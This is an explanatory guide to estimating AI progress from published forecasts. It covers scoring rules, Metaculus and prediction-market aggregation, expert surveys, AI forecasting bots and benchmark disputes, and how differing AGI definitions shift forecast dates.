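# Estimating AI progress from published predictions and forecast aggregates

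## What it means to estimate AI progress from other people's forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, how much computing power will go into them, or when they will reach a stated level of ability. Websites collect probabilities from thousands of volunteers, survey teams question researchers, traders buy and sell contracts on outcomes, research groups extend curves fitted to past data, and AI companies announce what they expect to build next. Anyone who needs an estimate can start from these forecasts, using tools that come mostly from statistics, weather forecasting and the psychology of judgment.

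Suppose that in October 2026 a college is planning a programming course for autumn 2028. The head of department has to estimate how capable the best AI systems will be by then, and she finds four figures. The first, invented for this example, is the 60-cent price of a prediction-market contract that pays one dollar if an AI system can do a programmer's week of work unaided by the end of 2028. The other three are real and appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked and revised. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that the length of task these systems can complete in half of their attempts doubled roughly every seven months from 2019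 to 2025. If that trend continues, it will reach week-long projects in the late 2020s, or around the turn of 2027 if a recent speed-up lasts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI systems" for late 2026 or early 2027.

The answers, then, are "probably", "in twenty years", "soon" and "about now". Much of this spread arises because the forecasts are about different things. Doing a week of programming is a far lower bar than doing every task humans do, and "powerful" could mean nearly anything. Some of the spread is real disagreement, but the head of department can't tell how much until she has worked out what each figure refers to.

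She uses other people's forecasts because they have information she lacks. METR has run the tests, the researchers know which lines of work are stuck, and a trader may have spent a month on a question she can give only an afternoon. Published forecasts also let her check her first guess. If she had guessed 10% and the contract stands at 60 cents, she would want to know whether she has missed something or the contract's wording is looser than she thought.

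Sarma and colleagues are blunt about the limits of consulting other people's forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work, has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of correctly predicting when it will. Skill at short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Forecasters and AI laboratories share social circles and incentives, so their errors can run in the same direction, and ten forecasts that rely on the same few arguments provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Forecasts also influence what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip makers planned around. An AI company's optimistic forecast may likewise attract the money that makes it come true.

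### Reading a probability forecast

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes/no question, the forecast is a single number, such as 60%. For a "when" or "how much" question, it is a curve, the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the outcome falls at or before each date or value. A quantile is the date or value at which the curve reaches a given probability. For a "when" question, the 10% quantile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event has happened. The median is the 50% quantile.

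Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recorded one such curve in a review of published AI forecasts. It shows the October 2022 aggregate forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, for when AGI would arrive. The numbers are long out of date and serve only as an example.

| By the year | Probability that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% |
| 2030 | 29% |
| 2039 | 50% |
| 2050 | 63% |
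| 2100 | 83% |
| 2193 | 90% |

The probability that AGI arrives between two dates is the difference between their cumulative probabilities, so the chance of arrival between 2030 and 2050 was 63 − 29 = 34%. A newspaper would have reported only the median, as "AGI in 2039", which leaves out most of the forecast, including a 17% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never. Someone planning two years ahead has little use for the median and needs the early part of the curve, where the probability rose by 19 points between 2025 and 2030, or about 4 points a year.

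The word "median" has two uses that are often confused. It can mean the middle of one forecaster's curve, as above, or the middle answer among many forecasters. If three people give 10%, 20% and 60%, the median forecast is 20%. A survey's "median date" usually involves both uses. It is the date at which a central answer across forecasters, chosen by some rule, reaches 50%.

### Scoring a forecast once the outcome is in

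The standard measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Metaculus, in an analysis of its own AI forecasts, gives two handy reference points: a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. (Some tournaments use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so comes out twice as large. Always saying 50% then scores 0.5, and a reader who mixes up the two versions will badly misjudge somebody.)

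Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely but is tempted to say 100% to look decisive. She should expect an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she says 80%, and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 if she says 100%. If the penalty were the gap itself, she would expect 0.32 for saying 80% and still 0.20 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if she should expect any other statement to do worse. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, in 1950, with being the first to look for a rule that forecasters couldn't exploit by being dishonest.

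The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 99% on an event that doesn't happen scores 0.98 under Brier, close to the worst possible score of 1, but 4.61 under the logarithmic score, where a forecast of 100% that proves wrong scores infinity.

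That difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster gave every event a 99% chance while another gave every event 70%. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.098 to 0.130, but the worse average logarithmic score, 0.47 to 0.44 (lower is better for both). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so calling someone "the most accurate forecaster" means little without naming the rule.

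The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the score to use for forecasts of dates and quantities. It adds up the Brier scores of the yes/no question "will the outcome fall at or below this point?" for every point on the scale. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone falls at the start of 2027 and a 50% chance that it falls at the start of 2031, and it falls at the start of 2028. Between 2027 and 2031, her probability that the milestone has already happened is 50%. The correct value is 0 for the one year before the milestone and 1 for the three years after it, so her CRPS is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 3 = 1 year. A forecaster who was certain of the start of 2031 would score 3 years, which is the size of the miss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the CRPS for this reason as a generalisation of the absolute error.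 Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1 before computing the CRPS, which makes the result roughly comparable with a Brier score.

Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated and still useless, for example by giving the long-run average chance of rain every day. Gneiting and Raftery want forecasts to be as sharp, meaning concentrated, as possible while remaining calibrated. It also takes many resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster is calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, five or fewer will happen in about 15% of cases by luck alone, so a record of five out of ten is only weak evidence of poor calibration.

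All of these scores depend on how hard the questions are. When each outcome has a 50% chance, even a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always answers 50%. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of questions. A platform that scores 0.12 on election questions is not necessarily better at forecasting than one that scores 0.20 on AI questions.

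### Where a forecast comes from

Epoch AI sorts forecasts into judgment-based ones and model-based ones, which are the output of an explicit model. The best-known model-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and evolution as reference points, and then projects when somebody could afford that much. The reference points range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² arithmetic operations, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement, but critics can see each input and change it. Epoch AI's summary lists the model's median as 2052.

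A judgment-based forecast is a probability that a person or group reaches by weighing everything they think is relevant, without relying on a single explicit model. In the same review, eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, had a combined median of 2043. Such forecasts can include considerations that no model covers, but an outsider can't break the number down into the assumptions behind it. People who make these forecasts have often read the models too, which matters when averaging the two kinds of forecast.

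Another distinction, independent of this one, is between taking the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case at hand, and taking the outside view, which means looking at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios too optimistic. In an example from the discussion site LessWrong, a person who can do 20% of a project per day takes the inside view and predicts that it will take five days. Taking the outside view, the same person predicts thirty, because the deadline is thirty days away and they finished every earlier project just before its deadline.

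The outside view is harder to apply to AI because it isn't obvious what counts as a similar case. In one attempt, the researcher Tom Davidson treats the history of the field as a run of failed trials. The simplest formula for such a run is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. If each year from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, through 2019 counts as one failure, the chance for 2020 is 1/66, or 1.5%. But the same rule would have given an absurd 50% in 1956, so Davidson examines lower starting values, along with other start dates and other definitions of a trial, all of which change the answer. Epoch AI's summary puts his median after 2100, at least half a century later than Cotra's. Most of that gap comes from their different kinds of reasoning rather than from disagreement about any fact about AI.

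The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use "inside view" and "outside view" in several related senses, and that some would rather drop the terms. Trend extrapolation, for example, is hard to classify. It ignores how the next system will work, which sounds like the outside view, but Epoch AI classifies Cotra's model, which extrapolates trends in cost and spending, as an inside view. It is safer to say which past cases a forecast relies on than to use either label.

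### Compute, benchmarks and doubling times

Many forecasts are about what goes into AI systems, such as training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second will perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

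A benchmark scores AI systems on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare their performance. Systems can reach the top of a benchmark's useful range. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test was barely useful for comparing them. When scores flatten near 90%, this may reflect the limits of the test more than a slowdown in AI progress. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers tune their systems to the tests that get attention.

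Quantities without a ceiling can grow by a steady factor, and forecasters describe that growth by its doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d months, its yearly growth factor is 2^(12/d). Conversely, a yearly growth factor of g means a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, which means it has doubled every 4.6 to 6 months.

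| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | × 2 | × 4 |
| 7 months | × 3.3 | × 10.8 |
| 6 months | × 4 | × 16 |
| 4 months | × 8 | × 64 |

Small differences in the assumed doubling time produce large differences in the forecast. Suppose that today's best system can manage ten-hour programming tasks half the time. If the length of task it can manage doubles every seven months, it will reach about 108 hours in two years, or just under three working weeks. If the length doubles every four months, it will reach 640 hours, or sixteen working weeks.

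To turn published forecasts into an estimate, the head of department should first write down a question precise enough to settle, with a date and her own rough guess. She then collects the relevant predictions, notes how each source produced its figure, and converts them to the same event, date and unit. Next, she tests the trends they rely on and looks up how similar forecasts turned out in the past. Finally, she combines the predictions that hold up, without counting the same evidence twice, records the resulting probabilities with her reasons, and revises them when new evidence arrives.

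## Collecting the predictions and knowing how each figure is made

The head of department's four figures came from a market, a survey, a trend and a company announcement, and each kind of source can be wrong for different reasons. A market price can be off because few people trade the contract, and a survey can be three years old. Before she copies down a number, she needs to know who produced it, what rule they used, what they gain from being right, and when they last updated it.

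### Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and enter a probability or, for a question about a date, a probability distribution over possible dates. Forecasters can change their answers until the question closes. The site hides the combined forecast while a question is new, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones. It then publishes a Community Prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median of the forecasts weighted by recency.

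The site gives newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. It ranks people's latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the forecast of rank n a weight proportional to e^√n. If four people answer 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, in that order, their weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4. The ordinary median is 45%, but the weighted median is 60%, because the two low answers carry only about a third of the total weight and the third answer takes the running total past half.

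If a question has 1,900 forecasters and all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 or so get half the weight and the newest 200 get about nine-tenths. The figure can therefore follow the news quickly, but it depends mostly on far fewer opinions than the number of forecasters shown on the page.

For dates and quantities, Metaculus averages the forecasters' curves with the same weights, and the headline date is where the averaged curve reaches 50%. A few people who don't expect the event before 2150 will extend the late end of the curve without moving that date much.

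Until November 2024 the site maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their track records and corrected for habitual over- or underconfidence. It was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. A discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* on the EA Forum gives 0.122 against 0.127 across all questions.

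Forecasters earn points, a place in the rankings and, in tournaments, a share of the prize money. These rewards work well for questions that resolve within months. The question about the first general AI system is set to close on 24 December 2199, and although it will resolve earlier if such a system arrives, forecasters can't count on earning points for it soon.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, works in a similar way on a smaller scale. Volunteers enter probabilities, the site combines them into a crowd forecast, and the reward is mainly a place on the leaderboard. Its questions are meant to be useful to American policymakers, so it is a better source for forecasts about export controls or chip production than about the arrival of AGI.

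### Prediction markets

A trader who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to make ten cents on a 60-cent contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the event is less likely than the price implies sell. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability, and it can change with every trade. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets with real money, while traders on Manifold use a play currency and compete mostly for standing.

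Reading the price as a probability is safest when many people trade and the payout is near. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in four years and a savings account pays 4% interest. That dollar is worth about 85 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of the event won't pay more than that. If everyone thinks the event is 5% likely, a "yes" contract is worth about 4 cents to them (0.05 × 85) and a "no" contract about 81 cents (0.95 × 85), so nobody has a reason to bet against the event until "yes" costs more than 19 cents. Any price between 4 and 19 cents is therefore consistent with a shared belief of 5%. For a shared belief of 50%, the range is 43 to 57 cents. Fees widen these ranges, and interest on open positions, which Kalshi has offered, narrows them.

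Long-dated markets also attract few traders. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* remarks that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years for a payoff. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a Metaculus question word for word. In April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036, apparently based on trades by 23 people. An expected year is a mean, whereas Metaculus publishes a median. If a forecaster gives 60% to 2030 and 40% to 2050, her median is 2030 and her mean is 2038. Part of any gap between the two sites' figures may come from this difference in method.

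Many of the traders are now programs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI use is flooding Kalshi and Polymarket. A founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Unless he was very lucky, many of the prices he traded against were wrong.

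### Expert panels and one-off surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). At its launch in June 2025, the panel had 339 experts, of whom 119 worked in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute reports each group's median separately and collects written reasons for the forecasts.

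LEAP runs a wave roughly every month, but most questions in each wave are new, so a particular figure may go a long time without an update. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from an earlier wave. That question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, had last been asked nine months earlier. The institute plans to track panelists' accuracy, which gives them a reason to answer questions about 2026 carefully. They have much less to gain from being right on the AGI question, because the panel will resolve it by vote, perhaps decades from now.

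One-off surveys reach more people but don't track how their views change. The 2023 survey behind the 2047 date collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The organisers asked each of them for three estimates, such as the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. Nobody has scored the respondents or asked them to update their answers, so the 2047 date reflects what they thought in 2023.

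### Models and trend lines

Modellers such as Cotra and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assign a range of values with probabilities to each quantity in their model, such as how fast research speeds up. A computer then runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new value for each quantity in each run. If AGI arrives by 2032 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the model's probability of AGI by 2032 is 30%. The modellers' reward is influence and reputation. They revise their models when they choose to, so a reader should note the version as well as the date.

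METR and Epoch AI mostly publish measurements, which other people turn into forecasts. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the system's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. METR adds a data point when it tests a new model. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of notable models and fits a line to the logarithms of those estimates. A forecast that extends either trend to 2028 should be attributed to whoever extended it.

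### Forecasts written by AI systems

Since 2024, programs built on language models have become a separate source of forecasts. A program searches the news, follows a set of instructions and returns a probability with reasons. FutureSearch, one company selling these forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, while a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, according to Hindustan Times.

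Metaculus has compared the best of these programs with its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their records on the site. The two teams answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. For a yes/no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists five seasons.

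| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means that when the bots give the true outcome 50%, the Pros typically give it 61%. At −1.25, the Pros give it between 50% and 51%. The −1.25 result comes from 99 questions, too few to rule out a tie or a modest lead for the Pros. Nine of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

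In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might overtake its community by April and the Pros by mid-2027. On 5 September, AI programs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning program in under 150 hours. But the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions all settle within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen and so has reason to judge the programs favorably, compares such cup placings to exhibition results.

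The more prominent dispute is about ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from published series such as share prices. The other half are "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess scores 50. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

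"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up about 41% of the time if the two sides were equally accurate. This result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a real difference too small to detect with the data.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has money at stake, but its main objection is sound and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes part of it. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally do both. The AI systems answered later questions, so comparing the scores requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. A reader of the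 institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is instead unfair to AI, because it compares a single model with the median of a group of people.

Good Judgment also suspects that some entrants copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price as the forecast.

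| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Both had seen the prices, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. On these figures, the parity between them means that each had a similarly small edge over a price it already had. Someone who already has the market price would learn little from most of these programs' forecasts.

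None of this tests a program on questions about AI in 2028. Astral Codex Ten accepts that AI forecasters match top humans on ordinary questions but lists conditional questions, long-range questions and questions about AI progress as unsettled. Both human and AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* describes an exception, a question the site asked about whether a bot would reach the top 100 of a tournament in early 2025. The Pros gave it a 0.7% chance because the bots then ranked 277th and 299th. The bots gave it 81%, and a bot did reach the top 100. But the bots had failed to find their current rank and were simply optimistic about AI, so this one lucky answer is poor evidence that they forecast AI progress well.

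### Readings for late 2026

The table gives each source's latest figure and its date. The two Metaculus questions about general AI each define it by a set of tests. The harder set includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person.

| Source | Date of reading | What the figure refers to | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | Date of the first "weakly general" AI system | 3 September 2027 (middle half: 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) |
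| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | Date of the first general AI system, on the harder tests | 8 November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Metaculus, 755 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | Highest score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles | 96.5 (middle half: 94.4 to 98.3) |
| Manifold, apparently 23 traders | April 2026 | Same criteria as the harder Metaculus question | 2036 (mean) |
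| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Year in which most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Year in which an AI system first completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 |
| METR, via the Forecasting Research Institute | 8 May 2026 | Measured 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model | 3 hours 6 minutes |
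| METR's trend, as Sarma and colleagues extend it | 2026 | Date when AI systems complete week-long projects half the time | Late 2020s, or around the turn of 2027 on the faster trend |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Year by which machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |

In the first row, the early end of the range falls a month before the reading. This is possible because Metaculus asks for the date on which a system meets the criteria, and it may settle the question well after that date. Forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed by 23 September, though some may not have updated their predictions.

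Such a table should also include Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Their prices can change within an hour, so the head of department should copy them from the sites on the day she makes her estimate, along with each contract's trading volume.

### What to write down for each prediction

A bare "LEAP: 2050" will be useless in six months. The full entry takes a few minutes:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
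| Date made | 20 April–11 May 2026 |
| Question text | Year in which more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, with the definition copied in full |
| Forecasters | Invited experts, from a panel that had 339 at launch; median answer |
| Distribution | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Conditions | Assumes that it happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |
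| Rationale | Main reasons on each side, from the full report on the wave |

The exact day a forecast was made matters. When the survey wave opened, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published the 3-hour result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so a forecaster answering on 10 May had very different information from one answering the same question on 21 April.

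The exact wording can change what a number means. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outdoes every human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. But the experts had estimated what percentage of panelists would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick it gives the same answer as someone who is only guessing, so the 23% isn't a probability. Critics pointed this out in late 2025, and the institute changed its wording. Even the post on the eighth wave defines AGI in two ways. In the body, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, while in a footnote it must outperform the best humans.

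Leaving out a forecast's condition can shift the estimated date by decades. For example, if AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does arrive before 2100, the overall probability of arrival by 2050 is about 40%.

Rationales show what forecasters think their numbers mean. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033), and the institute's blog post presented superforecasters as the group most bullish on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) went back to the full report and found that many of those who gave early dates had added that the benchmark favoured AI systems and that a win wouldn't mean much. Someone who saw only their dates would have thought them more bullish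 than they were.

### Stale copies and convenient choices

A June 2026 copy of the Metaculus page gave a median date of 23 June 2028 for the first weakly general system, with a 75% chance by March 2032. By late October the median was 3 September 2027. Drawing a straight line between the published points puts the probability that such a system arrives by the end of 2028 at a little over 53% on the June figures and about 65% on the October ones. Citing the June copy in late October would therefore understate the forecast by about 12 percentage points.

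Some articles also present old figures without saying how old they are. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* still says that the site "currently predicts" weak human-like AI for January 2026, but the question was open when that month ended.

Even the date on a saved copy can mislead. One copy of the page for the harder question, dated October 2025, shows a median of 29 November 2031 and 1,421 forecasters. Another, dated February 2025, shows a median of 4 April 2030 and 1,499 forecasters. The number of forecasters rarely falls, so the copy dated October is probably the older one. Anyone who trusted the dates would conclude that the crowd pushed its forecast back by 20 months during 2025. It is safest to open the live page and record the number of forecasters along with the median.

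The other error is harder to notice because every figure can be correct and come from a respectable source. Someone who expects fast progress could cite the Metaculus date for weakly general AI (2027), METR's faster trend (the turn of 2027) and Anthropic's announcement (late 2026 or early 2027), and report that three independent sources agree on 2027. A sceptic could cite the researcher survey (2047) and LEAP's superforecasters (2047) and experts (2050), and report agreement on the late 2040s.

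The choice of question can matter even within a single source: Metaculus gives 2027 or 2030 depending on which of its two questions one reads. To avoid choosing the answer she prefers, the head of department can list her sources and the exact questions before she looks at any answers. She then records every answer, and if she drops one, she writes down a reason she would have accepted had the number gone the other way.

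## Putting the predictions on a common footing

The head of department now has a list of dates, but the 2047 in one row and the 2050 in another may refer to different events. Before she compares the figures, she has to check which event each one refers to, what conditions apply, and whether each percentage is a probability.

### What each source means by advanced AI

The research group AI Impacts used two targets in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) sets out both in full. The table lists them alongside Metaculus's two questions, the AGI question in the LEAP expert panel, and the "automated coder" whose arrival the AI Futures Project tries to date with its model.

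| Target | What the AI has to do | Physical work? | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | When somebody could build it |
| Full automation of labor, AI Impacts | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | When somebody could build it |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Pass a basic Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and SAT mathematics, and learn an old video game | No | When developers have tested and announced it |
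| General AI, Metaculus | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car | Yes | When developers have tested and announced it |
| AGI, LEAP | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | No | When it is on sale and most panelists agree that it qualifies |
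| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | Take over all the coding at a company that is developing AGI | No | When such a company has it |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. HLMI therefore implies full automation of labor. Either one also implies that somebody could build an automated coder, because programming is both a task and an occupation. An automated coder implies none of the other five.

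LEAP's AGI and HLMI overlap, but a system can meet either definition without meeting the other. An AI system that does all office work but can't fix a pipe could meet LEAP's definition and would fail the HLMI one. HLMI counts as soon as somebody could build it, while LEAP's AGI must be on sale and a majority of the panel must agree that it qualifies. The harder Metaculus question matches neither definition well. A system without a robot body would fail its model car assembly test even if it were an excellent lawyer, and a system that passes all four tests might still be a bad lawyer.

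These implications are useful because if A can't happen without B, then B is at least as likely as A to have happened by any given date. Respondents to the 2023 survey collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. To be consistent, they should give at least a 10% chance that by then somebody could build a machine that does a programmer's week of work. This gives the head of department a lower bound for her own question, but a low one, since the true probability could be 10% or 95%. Forecasts about very demanding targets rarely give her anything better.

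Looser definitions bring the dates much closer. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of reaching it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Quoting 2034 as the date when AI replaces office workers would therefore be off by about a decade. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers an October 2026 poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, with no cost limit and no requirement to cover every occupation.

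The original wording is worth finding even when a careful source has summarised it. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions to respondents were "Think feasibility, not adoption."

### How the wording changed the AI Impacts dates

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It offered $50 and kept the topic vague in the invitation so that people with strong views on AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to respond. About 15% of those with working addresses responded. AI Impacts gave each question to a random subset, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor. Because the groups were random, any difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the questions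 they saw.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. These researchers also expected HLMI earlier (by 11 years, in Grace and colleagues' analysis), so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. This effect is small compared with that of the wording.

The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor. Since HLMI implies full automation, the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but offer several guesses. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases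 may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The contradiction persists in the latest edition, which researchers answered in December 2024 and whose results AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The head of department should replace the 2047 on her list with 2042 and note that the new figure was already more than 18 months old when it was published.

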